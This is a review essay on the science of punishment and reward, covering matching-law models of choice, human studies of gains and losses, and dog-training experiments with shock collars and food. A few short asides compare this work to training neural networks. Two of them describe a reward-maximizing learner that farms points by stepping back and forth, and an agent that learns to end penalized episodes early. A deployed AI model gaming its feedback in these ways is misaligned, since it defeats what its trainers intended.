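Thorndike's later view, that punishment works by making the learner do something else, is hard to test in an experiment that records only presses on one lever, because an animal that presses less must be doing something else. Dunham (1971) criticized researchers for usually inferring the alternative behavior from the absence of the punished one instead of measuring it separately. He found no direct evidence for Thorndike's view.

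Two levers make it easier to test. When an animal can choose between two sources of food, it tends to divide its responses roughly in proportion to the food it gets from each, a regularity called the matching law. If one lever pays 60 pellets an hour and the other 30, the animal presses the first about twice as often. Researchers have added punishment to this law in two ways. Let B stand for the number of responses on each lever, R for the rate of reward and P for the rate of punishment, and let c be the number of rewards that one punisher is worth. In the direct-suppression model, punishment subtracts from the value of the response that produced it:

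$$\frac{B_1}{B_2}=\frac{R_1-cP_1}{R_2-cP_2}$$

In the competitive-suppression model, punishment on one lever instead adds to the value of the other:

$$\frac{B_1}{B_2}=\frac{R_1+cP_2}{R_2+cP_1}$$

The second model comes from Deluty (1976), who gave rats two levers with equal rewards and raised the rate of shocks on one of them. The rats moved to the other lever. Both models predict this, so the result doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ when the two levers have different rewards but equal punishment. The table uses 60 and 30 pellets an hour as an example, with c set to 1.

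| Shocks per hour on each lever | Direct suppression | Competitive suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 to 1 | 1.75 to 1 |
| 20 | 4.0 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 25 | 7.0 to 1 | 1.55 to 1 |

Subtracting the same amount from the values of both levers increases the richer lever's relative advantage, while adding the same amount reduces it. Early experiments found that equal punishment strengthened animals' preference for the richer lever, which supports direct suppression, the view that punishment subtracts from the value of the punished behavior.

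Later work has made this less convincing. *Toward a contemporary quantitative model of punishment* (2018) reanalyzed earlier data and found that direct suppression didn't clearly outperform a version of the matching law with no punishment term. In *Punishment and dynamic choice*, Fontes and colleagues (2025) then tested direct suppression in sessions that each included seven reward ratios, with no signal when the ratio changed. Equal punishment again strengthened the preference for the richer option, but raising the punishment rate didn't strengthen it further. According to the table, the preference should have kept growing. When punishment rates were unequal, responding shifted toward the less punished option, but this didn't fit the model's predictions either.

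*A contemporary quantitative model for continuous choice under reinforcing and punishing contingencies* (Klapes and colleagues, 2025) compared five new models with the ordinary matching law. Thirty people each worked through 36 pairs of reward schedules, which gave far more data per person than most earlier studies had. The best model treated the ratio of rewards and the ratio of punishers as separate influences, each with its own sensitivity, and multiplied them. It outperformed the subtractive and additive models and received 99% of the statistical weight among the models compared.

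This is the strongest evidence so far about people, but it isn't conclusive. If punishment is equal on both sides, the ratio of punishers is 1, so multiplying by it has no effect. The model can explain why equal punishment sharpened preferences in the experiment by Fontes and colleagues only if punishment also changes how sensitive the subjects are to reward. Their own fits suggest that it does.

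A softmax policy partly fits each older model. A penalty lowers the logit of the penalized output, as in direct suppression, and also raises the logits of the alternatives, especially those that were already likely.

Something similar can happen in rats. Fontes and colleagues (2018) taught rats to press a lever for food, then stopped the food and rewarded them for poking their noses into a slot instead. When nose-poking began to produce shocks as well as food, the rats went back to pressing the lever, as they had first learned to do, although it still produced no food.

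The comparison between animals and networks has limits. A rat can stop responding altogether, but a network must produce some output, so a penalty can't lower the probability of every output at once. Equal punishment on two levers also differs from adding a negative constant to every reward. In the example, each lever delivers 20 shocks an hour, but the animal presses the rich lever twice as often, so it gets half as many shocks per press there. A reinforcement-learning agent given those penalties would also shift toward the rich lever.

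### Gains and losses in people

Experiments with people usually replace food and shocks with money or points, which lets researchers give rewards and penalties of exactly the same size. In 2008, Erin Rasmussen and Christopher Newland had five people click a mouse to earn money from two sources. Without losses, none of them favored either source beyond what it paid. When clicking on one source also lost them money at times, they developed a threefold bias toward the other. The bias remained after subtracting the losses from the gains, though it should have disappeared if losing a penny only canceled earning one. Rasmussen and Newland concluded that a loss takes away more value than an equal gain adds.

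*Reward and punishment act as distinct factors in guiding behavior* (Kubanek, Snyder and Abrams, 2015) found a different asymmetry. The researchers varied how much money people gained or lost after each choice and recorded what they chose next. People tended to repeat a choice after a gain, and more so when the gain was larger. They tended to avoid a choice after a loss, but the size of the loss made no difference. In a REINFORCE update, by contrast, doubling the size of a penalty doubles the change in the logits.

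These results are compatible. If avoidance is about the same after any loss, a small loss can have more effect than an equal gain, while a large loss has less. The claim that losses count double would then be true only for some amounts, which may be one reason experiments on monetary choice don't reliably find that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

The frequency of a penalty may matter more than its size. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023) tested this with 94 people playing a game in which one action could lead to an attack that took away some of their points. For 41 of them, the risk was 10% and the attack took 40% of their points. For the other 53, the risk was 40% and the attack took 10%. The expected loss was 4% each time in both groups, but the people who got frequent, mild penalties learned to avoid the action better. A rare penalty makes it harder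 to notice which action is responsible. In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019) likewise found that rats that kept pressing a punished lever had failed to learn that their pressing caused the shocks. These rats disliked the shocks as much as other rats did and did not want the food more.

Other experiments find little or no overall difference in how well people learn from rewards and penalties. In *Anatomical dissociation of intracerebral signals for reward and punishment prediction errors in humans* (2021), 20 patients with electrodes in their brains learned which of two cues to choose. After 24 trials, they had chosen correctly 71.4% of the time when trying to win and 71.5% when trying to avoid losing. But they took much longer to decide when they might lose (1.09 seconds) than when they might win (0.70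 seconds).

Avoiding a loss may act as a kind of reward. *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* (2006) found that 16 people learned to prefer actions that made a bad outcome less likely, although they more clearly preferred actions that made a reward more likely. Conversely, *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* (2011) points out that getting nothing should act as a punishment when a person expects to win, since it falls below the average result of a correct choice. A baseline has the same effect in network training. In the 2011 experiment, people largely neglected punishments when learning what to do, although the punishments were just as informative as the rewards.

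Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in their tasks. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (2012), people had to learn either to press a button or to hold back, sometimes to win money and sometimes to avoid losing it. Averaged over both kinds of response, they did equally well with gains and losses. But they were better at learning to press when they could win and better at learning to hold back when they could lose. An experiment that rewards people for acting and punishes them for acting wrongly therefore mixes the effect of reward or punishment with the effect of having to act or hold back, and it may show an advantage for either method depending on the balance between acting and holding back.

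Rewards and penalties also change how people work. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* (2021) varied both between 1 and 10 cents per response. Larger rewards made people faster without changing their accuracy, while larger penalties made them slower and more accurate. Both effects recurred in a new group of 65 people. Griffiths and Beierholm (2017), in *Opposing effects of reward and punishment on human vigor*, found that an immediate threat of punishment made people respond faster, but they slowed down as the overall rate of punishment rose. Slowing down made sense because it reduced the number of punishments they got.

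*Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* (2026) describes reward learning as generally favoring choices that have already been rewarded, and punishment learning as involving more exploration. A person who wins can repeat the same choice, but one who loses knows only what to avoid. The link between punishment and exploration also somewhat resembles the bandit experiments, in which lowering every reward made agents keep trying different arms.

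### Motor skills

The effects of rewards and penalties on how people learn movements depend on the task. When 72 people practiced for money, those who faced penalties got faster at pressing keys in a repeating order, with hardly any increase in mistakes. In a task where people squeezed a handle to keep a cursor on a moving target, penalties made performance worse, and only the people who got rewards improved during training. Neither rewards nor penalties affected how much people remembered an hour, a day or two, or 30 days later.

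One possible reason is that penalties increase small, unintended variations in movement, which would disrupt a steady grip but hardly affect a key press. The tasks may also have differed in how much information they provided, since the target task gave people continuous feedback on how far off they were, but the researchers didn't vary this separately.

The stage of training matters as well. In *The effects of reward and punishment on the performance of ping-pong ball bouncing* (2024), penalties helped people most on the first day and rewards helped them most on the third. Beginners make many mistakes, so they lose many points under penalties, which gives them a strong reason to try harder. Most earlier experiments that found an advantage for penalties lasted only one day, and their results might have been different after three.

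### Claimed side effects

Many psychologists who accept that punishment works still advise against it because of its possible side effects. They usually cite fear, attempts to escape, aggression, and a drop in activity that goes beyond the punished behavior. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* adds that the unwanted behavior often stops at once, which reinforces the punisher's use of punishment.

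In *Punishment and its putative fallout*, Fontes and Shahan (2021) checked claims about the side effects of punishment against decades of experiments. They focused mainly on psychologist Murray Sidman's warning that punishment leads to escape, aggression and attempts to strike back at the punisher. They considered the concerns reasonable but found no strong evidence that these side effects are universal, long-lasting or specific to punishment. They also noted that there has been very little research on many of the effects, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that punishment is harmless.

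The claim about general suppression is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can punish one response and measure another. In *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* (2026), rats pressed two levers for food, and every tenth press on one of them brought a shock. The rats cut back on that lever much more than on the other, and strongly preferred the safe one when they could choose. In Broomer and Bouton's experiment, yoked rats got exactly as many shocks as the punished rats, but not as a result of pressing. Their pressing fell at first and then returned to about its original rate, so general fear of the chamber explained only a temporary part of the effect.

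Punishment makes some animals respond less even in sessions without it. *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior* (2024) divided 48 rats working for sweet food into those that were sensitive to shock and those that resisted it. The sensitive rats also pressed less in sessions without shocks, but the resistant rats did not, a difference that an average over all the rats would have hidden.

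Shock can cause aggression or, when it follows an aggressive act, suppress it. A painful shock can make two rats in the same cage fight. In *Some effects of punishment on pain-elicited aggression*, Baenninger and colleagues (1969) gave rats a second shock each time they fought. The fighting stopped, but it returned when the extra shocks ended.

Evidence about escape often comes from experiments designed to teach it. Church warned against treating these experiments as evidence about punishment, because a stimulus that suppresses a response doesn't necessarily teach an animal to get away. Azrin punished pigeons with shocks lasting less than a tenth of a second, which is probably too short for a bird to learn to escape from. In people, *Behavioral and Emotional Responding to Punishment in ADHD* found that children with ADHD showed more and more negative facial expressions over time when a game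 included punishment. They also reacted more to reward than other children did, so their expressions may partly reflect a stronger response to consequences in general.

Fear and aggression have no obvious counterpart in a parameter update, but escape and general suppression do. An agent penalized at every step may learn to end the episode early, which resembles escape. Repeatedly penalizing one unlikely output can nearly eliminate other outputs that nobody penalized, which resembles general suppression. Both effects follow from the mathematics of training and don't depend on how unpleasant the penalty is.

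### Rewards and punishments as messages

All these experiments treat a reward or punishment as something the learner wants or wants to avoid. People often also use rewards and punishments to send each other messages. A parent who says "good" when a child puts on one shoe is telling the child to carry on, and would be surprised if the child kept taking the shoe off and putting it back on to hear the word again.

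In 2019, Mark Ho and colleagues tested whether people who teach with rewards and punishments mean them as incentives or as messages. Participants gave rewards and punishments to a simulated learner, such as a dog that had to reach a house by a path without walking through a garden. If people mean their feedback as an incentive, they should make sure the dog can't collect more reward by going in circles than by going home. If they mean it as a message, they should praise each correct step and criticize each wrong one without worrying about the total.

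Across three sets of experiments, people strongly tended to use feedback as a message, which can easily go wrong with a learner that maximizes reward. Suppose a teacher gives +2 for a step toward the house and −1 for a step back. A learner that understands the message walks straight to the house, but one that adds up the numbers can keep stepping forward and back, gaining 1 point each time. Knox and Stone's trainers created this kind of loop with their praise.

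The same −1 penalty can therefore have different effects depending on how the learner uses it. Increasing the penalty to −10 adds little if the learner treats it only as a message that it went the wrong way, but if the learner adds up rewards, the larger penalty would remove the net gain in reward from the loop.

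## Dog-training studies: effectiveness and side effects of aversive methods

Arguments about how to train dogs often combine the question of whether a method changes the dog's behavior with the question of what else it does to the dog. A shock could stop a dog from chasing sheep, make it anxious, or do both.

Researchers usually compare "aversive" methods, which use something unpleasant, with "reward-based" methods, which use something pleasant. Either kind can punish or reinforce behavior, so these studies test the effects of unpleasant stimuli more than those of punishment in general.

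### Stress in training classes

*Does training method matter?* (Vieira de Castro, Fuchs and colleagues, 2020) studied 92 pet dogs at seven training schools around Porto, Portugal. The researchers classified the schools by counting the trainers' rewards and punishments in videos of their classes. At two schools, 76% and 84% of these were aversive, such as leash jerks, slaps and shouting. At two "mixed" schools, 22% and 37% were aversive, and at the other three none were. All the schools taught similar skills, such as sitting, coming when called and walking on a loose leash.

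The researchers then filmed about 15 minutes of three classes per dog and counted behaviors that earlier studies had linked to stress. They also measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the dogs' saliva.

| Average per dog | Reward schools | Mixed schools | Aversive schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip licks per class | 4.1 | 17.8 | 55.9 |
| Yawns per class | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Cortisol at home (μg/dL) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
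| Cortisol after class (μg/dL) | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The cortisol figures come from only 31 dogs, and the rise after class differed significantly only between the aversive and reward schools. Dogs in all the groups rarely yelped, so Vieira de Castro and colleagues suggest the distress was more emotional than physical.

Owners chose the schools, so the dogs may have differed from the start. The groups differed in breed, age, and how many dogs lived with children. But cortisol levels at home were similar, which suggests that something in the classes caused the rise.

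Another weakness is that the first author, who knew which methods each school used, counted the stress behaviors in 76% of the videos. Observers who didn't know could still have guessed from seeing a trainer jerk a leash. Expectations may have influenced some of the counts but are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 56 lip licks to 4.

Equipment seemed to matter less than how often trainers used aversive methods. Dogs showed more signs of stress at a school that used only choke collars than at a mixed school that used pinch and shock collars. The choke-collar school was also the only one that rewarded dogs with petting instead of food, so a lack of good rewards may have added to the stress.

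### How a food bowl measures pessimism

To test whether the effects lasted outside class, Vieira de Castro and colleagues also gave 79 of the dogs a cognitive bias test. A bowl on one side of a room always contained a piece of sausage, and a bowl on the other side was always empty. After about 27 trials on average, the dogs ran faster to the side with food. The researchers then put an empty bowl at one of three places between the two sides and timed how long each dog took to reach it.

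A dog presumably runs faster to the middle bowl if it expects food there. People and animals in a bad mood tend to expect worse outcomes in ambiguous situations, so researchers call the slow dogs "pessimistic" and infer that they are in a worse mood. The test measures only running speed, so both the expectation and the mood are inferred.

Dogs from the aversive schools were slower than dogs from the reward schools to reach every bowl, including the one that always contained food. Vieira de Castro and colleagues argue that a bad mood can also make a reward seem less valuable. But the dogs might instead have liked sausage less or been warier of running around a strange room, and either could have slowed them without their being pessimistic.

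Casey and colleagues found a pattern that fits pessimism better. They tested 50 pairs of dogs matched by breed type, age group, sex and whether they were neutered. In each pair, one owner reported using at least two aversive methods from a list that included choke chains, water pistols, smacking and electronic collars, and the other reported using none. The two groups learned the task equally quickly and did not differ significantly in how fast they ran to the two training bowls. But the dogs trained with aversive methods were significantly slower to reach the middle bowl and the one closest to the food side.

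Even so, the causation could be reversed, because a nervous dog may develop behavior problems that lead its owner to try punishment. Matching dogs by breed and age doesn't rule this out. Casey and colleagues also had no data on how often or how recently the owners had used the methods.

A dog can become pessimistic without any punishment. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that randomly assigned dogs to be rewarded for either all or only 60% of their correct responses. Both groups learned equally fast, but the dogs that got fewer rewards were more pessimistic afterward. Dogs at the aversive schools in Porto may also have received fewer rewards, which could explain part of their slowness.

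### Electronic collars and obedience

An electronic collar gives a dog an electric shock on the neck when the trainer presses a button on a remote control. Manufacturers recommend these collars for dogs that chase animals or don't come when called.

Owners' opinions are poor evidence of whether electronic collars work. *The use of electronic collars for training domestic dogs* (2012) found that owners who used rewards reported success more often than owners who used the collars, but their dogs' problems may have been milder. In *Training Methods Used by Dog Guardians in the United States* (2024), most owners who had attended classes rated the method their class had used as the most effective.

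In *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, China, Mills and Cooper (2020) measured obedience directly in 63 dogs, each given up to 150 minutes of training over five days. Trainers nominated by collar manufacturers taught one group with electronic collars and another without them. Trainers from an organization that opposes the collars taught the third group, mainly with food.

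| | Collar | Same trainers, no collar | Reward-focused trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came at the first command | 71.0% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Sat at the first command | 76.8% | 72.7% | 83.5% |
| Did not come at all | 2.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Time to start coming | 1.35 s | 1.24 s | 1.13 s |

The reward-focused group did best, although complete disobedience was rare in all three groups. But that group had different trainers and trained in spring, while the others trained in a cold, snowy winter. Its advantage could therefore come from the trainers' skill or general style.

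The first two groups are easier to compare because they had the same trainers and the researchers assigned dogs to them at random. The collar made no clear difference to obedience, but the trainers used more hand and leash signals when they couldn't use it, including what looked like sharp pulls on the leash. The comparison therefore suggests that shocks worked no better than other kinds of pressure, but it doesn't show how dogs would have done without any pressure.

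The share of commands the dogs obeyed did not change significantly over the five days, so the differences between groups may partly reflect how obedient the dogs already were. The time they took to sit is better evidence that training had an effect. All three groups sat about equally quickly on the first day, but the dogs taught by the collar trainers then became slower, whether or not they wore an active collar.

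The study also did not measure chasing, although 51 of the 63 dogs had come for help with it. The dogs were usually on a 10-meter leash and spent about 70% of the time within a meter of the trainer. Owners who buy a collar to stop chasing need it to work when the dog is far away and running after a sheep.

Sargisson and McLean (2021) raised this problem in a commentary. They thought China and colleagues went well beyond their results in concluding that there was no evidence that collars are necessary. In *Response* (Cooper, Mills and China, 2021), the original team defended its methods and said it had made no specific recommendations about legislation.

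The two sides also disagreed about how to use a collar. The trainers in China and colleagues' study were supposed to find a level of shock suited to each dog, give a warning vibration first, and let the dog avoid the shock by obeying, which is mainly negative reinforcement. According to Cooper and colleagues, Sargisson and McLean recommend strong shocks as punishment for predatory behavior. Even if the first method doesn't improve obedience, we learn little from that about whether strong shocks stop a dog from chasing prey.

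### Stopping a chase

*Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods* (Johnson and Wynne, 2024) tested chasing directly. Johnson and Wynne recruited 30 dogs, kept the 19 that consistently chased a fast-moving piece of plastic on a string, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The same two professional trainers worked with all the dogs.

In the shock group, the trainer said "banana" and pressed the button when the dog reached the lure. The collar started at level 6 out of 10, and the trainer adjusted it for each dog. In the two food groups, the dogs first had a 20-minute session in which they heard "banana" before each treat. During the chase, the trainer said the word when the dog crossed a line 23 meters away and dropped a treat into a bowl at the starting point. One food group trained with the lure at full speed from the beginning, while the other started with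 a stationary lure.

The dogs in the shock group stopped chasing within one or two sessions. All the dogs then took four tests without shocks or treats. The table shows how many did not chase.

| Test | Shock group (6 dogs) | Food groups (11 dogs) |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer says "banana" at the line | 6 | 0 |
| Trainer says nothing | 6 | 0 |
| Dog alone in the field | 6 | 0 |
| New field and new lure, with "banana" | 4 | 0 |

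In the last test, two of the four successful dogs stopped when they heard the word, and the other two never tried to chase. (The paper's abstract says that 67% of the shock group chased the new lure, but according to the results, 67% is the share that did *not*.)

The samples were small, but the difference was so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. If the method had no effect, the probability of all six successes in the first test falling in the shock group would be about 1 in 12,000.

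Johnson and Wynne removed two of the shock group's original eight dogs because the dogs had received more than 20 shocks, the maximum the ethics committee allowed. Counting both dogs as failures in every test would lower the success rate to 75% in the first three tests and 50% in the last. The difference from the food groups would still be very large, but the method would look less reliable.

All the tests took place the day after training ended, and the dogs were still wearing their collars. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a dog would still not chase without a collar, or a year later.

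Johnson and Wynne summarize longer-term evidence from New Zealand, where dogs must learn to avoid kiwi before they can enter the birds' habitat. Trainers shock the dogs when they touch stuffed or frozen kiwi. A year later, only 12.7% of the 55 dogs tested showed any interest in the birds. Records of nearly 1,200 dogs show that 89% needed only one shock in their first session, and that their avoidance had weakened after three years.

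These studies had no comparison group of dogs that never received shocks, so their results may not be due entirely to the shocks. Johnson and Wynne also describe a Norwegian study of 114 dogs and free-roaming sheep, in which even dogs that had received no shocks were less interested in sheep a year later. The dogs that had received shocks changed more, but there were only 14 of them.

### What the chase experiment says about distress

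Every dog in the shock group yelped when shocked, presumably in pain. Johnson and Wynne saw no other clear signs of distress, but they could have missed many. The dogs moved too fast for the cameras to capture lip licking, ear position or posture, and lip licking was the behavior that differed most between the schools in Porto. The observers also recorded behavior only while the lure was running. Once the dogs in the shock group stopped chasing the lure, they spent more time staring at it than the other dogs did, which Johnson and Wynne think may indicate frustration.

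The hormone data are even weaker. Only nine dogs provided a fecal sample every day, including the two that the researchers removed. That left two dogs from the shock group and five from the food groups.

Cortisol measurements have also given contradictory results in other studies. *The Welfare Consequences and Efficacy of Training Pet Dogs* (2014) measured cortisol in the project that supplied China and colleagues' videos. Johnson and Wynne report that the reward-focused group had the highest cortisol in saliva, although dogs in the collar group yawned and suddenly turned away more often.

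The shocks may still have caused little lasting stress, because they were predictable. In an experiment by Schalke and colleagues (2007), also described by Johnson and Wynne, laboratory beagles received shocks at the collar's highest setting. Cortisol rose least in dogs shocked for moving toward simulated prey, more in dogs shocked for ignoring a command, and most in dogs shocked at random. This fits laboratory findings that timing matters. It also means an inexperienced owner who presses the button at the wrong moment could cause more stress than Johnson and Wynne's trainers did.

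### Was the food training a fair test?

Bastos, Warren and Krupenye (2024), in *What evidence can validate a dog training method?*, argue that the food-trained dogs never learned anything to do instead of chasing. They also challenge the conclusion that shock collars have minimal effects on welfare.

illis.se's *A critique of the "banana" shock collar study* goes into more detail. The dogs had no practice at running back to the trainer before they had to do it during a chase. Each dog that ignored the word got to keep chasing, which was itself a reward. The trainers adjusted the strength of the shock for each dog, but did nothing similar with the food. Both trainers also used electronic collars in their own work and may have been less skilled with rewards. The site promotes reward-based training and wants the paper retracted, but these points follow from the published procedure.

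The food may not have been very attractive even without a lure to compete with it. In the first session, a treat arrived every five seconds, or 720 per hour, but observers recorded only about 420 to 470 instances of eating per hour. Unless the observers sometimes counted several treats as one, the dogs left about a third or more of the food.

Johnson and Wynne don't appear to have published a reply to Bastos and colleagues, but they had answered similar objections during peer review. When a reviewer asked whether the treats worked as rewards, they said they had no data on this and added it to the paper's limitations. They also accept that slower, more gradual food training might have worked, but they gave all groups about the same amount of time because trainers often cite speed as an advantage of the collar.

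*A Critical Evaluation of Johnson and Wynne's (2024) Methodology*, a preprint, criticizes the experiment for departing from a reward-based method that Johnson and Wynne cite. It argues from other research that rewards can stop chasing when trainers use them properly, but it doesn't show that they can do so in the same amount of time with dogs like those in the experiment.

The criticisms explain only why the food-trained dogs failed. Even if the food training taught those dogs nothing, they still served as a comparison group for the shock-trained dogs, because they saw the same lure in the same field and kept chasing it. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that shocks can quickly stop a chase, but poor evidence that rewards can't.

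### Building a new behavior and stopping an old one

The results of China and colleagues and of Johnson and Wynne would both make sense if rewards are better for teaching a new behavior and punishment is better for stopping a strong existing one. A study of 42 police dogs, which Johnson and Wynne describe, provides some further support. Handlers tried to stop the dogs from leaving their side to go after a decoy. A shock collar worked for 39 dogs and a pinch collar for 32. A signal that the dog would lose a reward worked for only three, because 38 dogs never learned to respond to it.

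But rewards can also stop an existing behavior if the dog learns to do something else instead. *Improving dog training methods* (Vieira de Castro, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) mentions an earlier study in which a remote-controlled food dispenser taught dogs not to bark, jump up or crowd around the door when visitors arrived. In Johnson and Wynne's experiment, three of the six dogs that started with a stationary lure, a piece of plastic lying on the grass, came back for food when they heard the word, but they stopped doing so once the lure moved and they could chase it. The strength of the competing reward may therefore matter more than whether the goal is to start or stop a behavior. Johnson and Wynne suggest that a chance to chase a ball might have worked better than food.

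The two experiments also counted success differently. A dog in the shock group passed a test if it did anything except chase, so it only had to learn what to avoid, which a shock on reaching the lure made clear. A dog that has to come or sit must learn a particular action, and a shock alone doesn't identify that action. Each method's apparent advantage could therefore come partly from how well the information it gave the dog suited the task.

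A better test would use both methods for both kinds of task. Vieira de Castro, Araújo and colleagues planned a similar test with 30 Portuguese military and police dogs, randomly assigned to training with rewards alone or with a mixture of rewards and aversive methods. Two exercises would require the dog to hold back, by ignoring food on the ground or stopping halfway when called. The other two would require it to fetch a dumbbell or put objects in a basket. Judges who didn't know how each dog was trained would score the results, and the dogs would repeat the test six months later.

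The 2021 paper only describes a planned trial, and no results seem to have appeared. The trial would exclude shock and pinch collars, and all the dogs had previously been trained with mixed methods, so it could not settle the dispute over electronic collars. The paper counts nine earlier comparisons of effectiveness in dogs and horses. Five favored rewards, one favored aversive methods and three found no difference, but this count gives weak and strong studies equal weight.

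No new trials appear to have directly compared the methods in 2025 or 2026. *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods* (2026) still treats Johnson and Wynne's experiment as the one notable exception to the evidence in favor of rewards, but notes that much of that evidence is correlational. The *COMPASS Guidelines for Conducting Welfare-Focused Research into Behaviour Modification of Animals* (2026) recommend long-term follow-up where feasible, which Johnson and Wynne's experiment lacked. Ethical concerns make trials comparing the methods harder to run, which Vieira de Castro and colleagues gave as a reason for studying dogs whose owners had already chosen a school.
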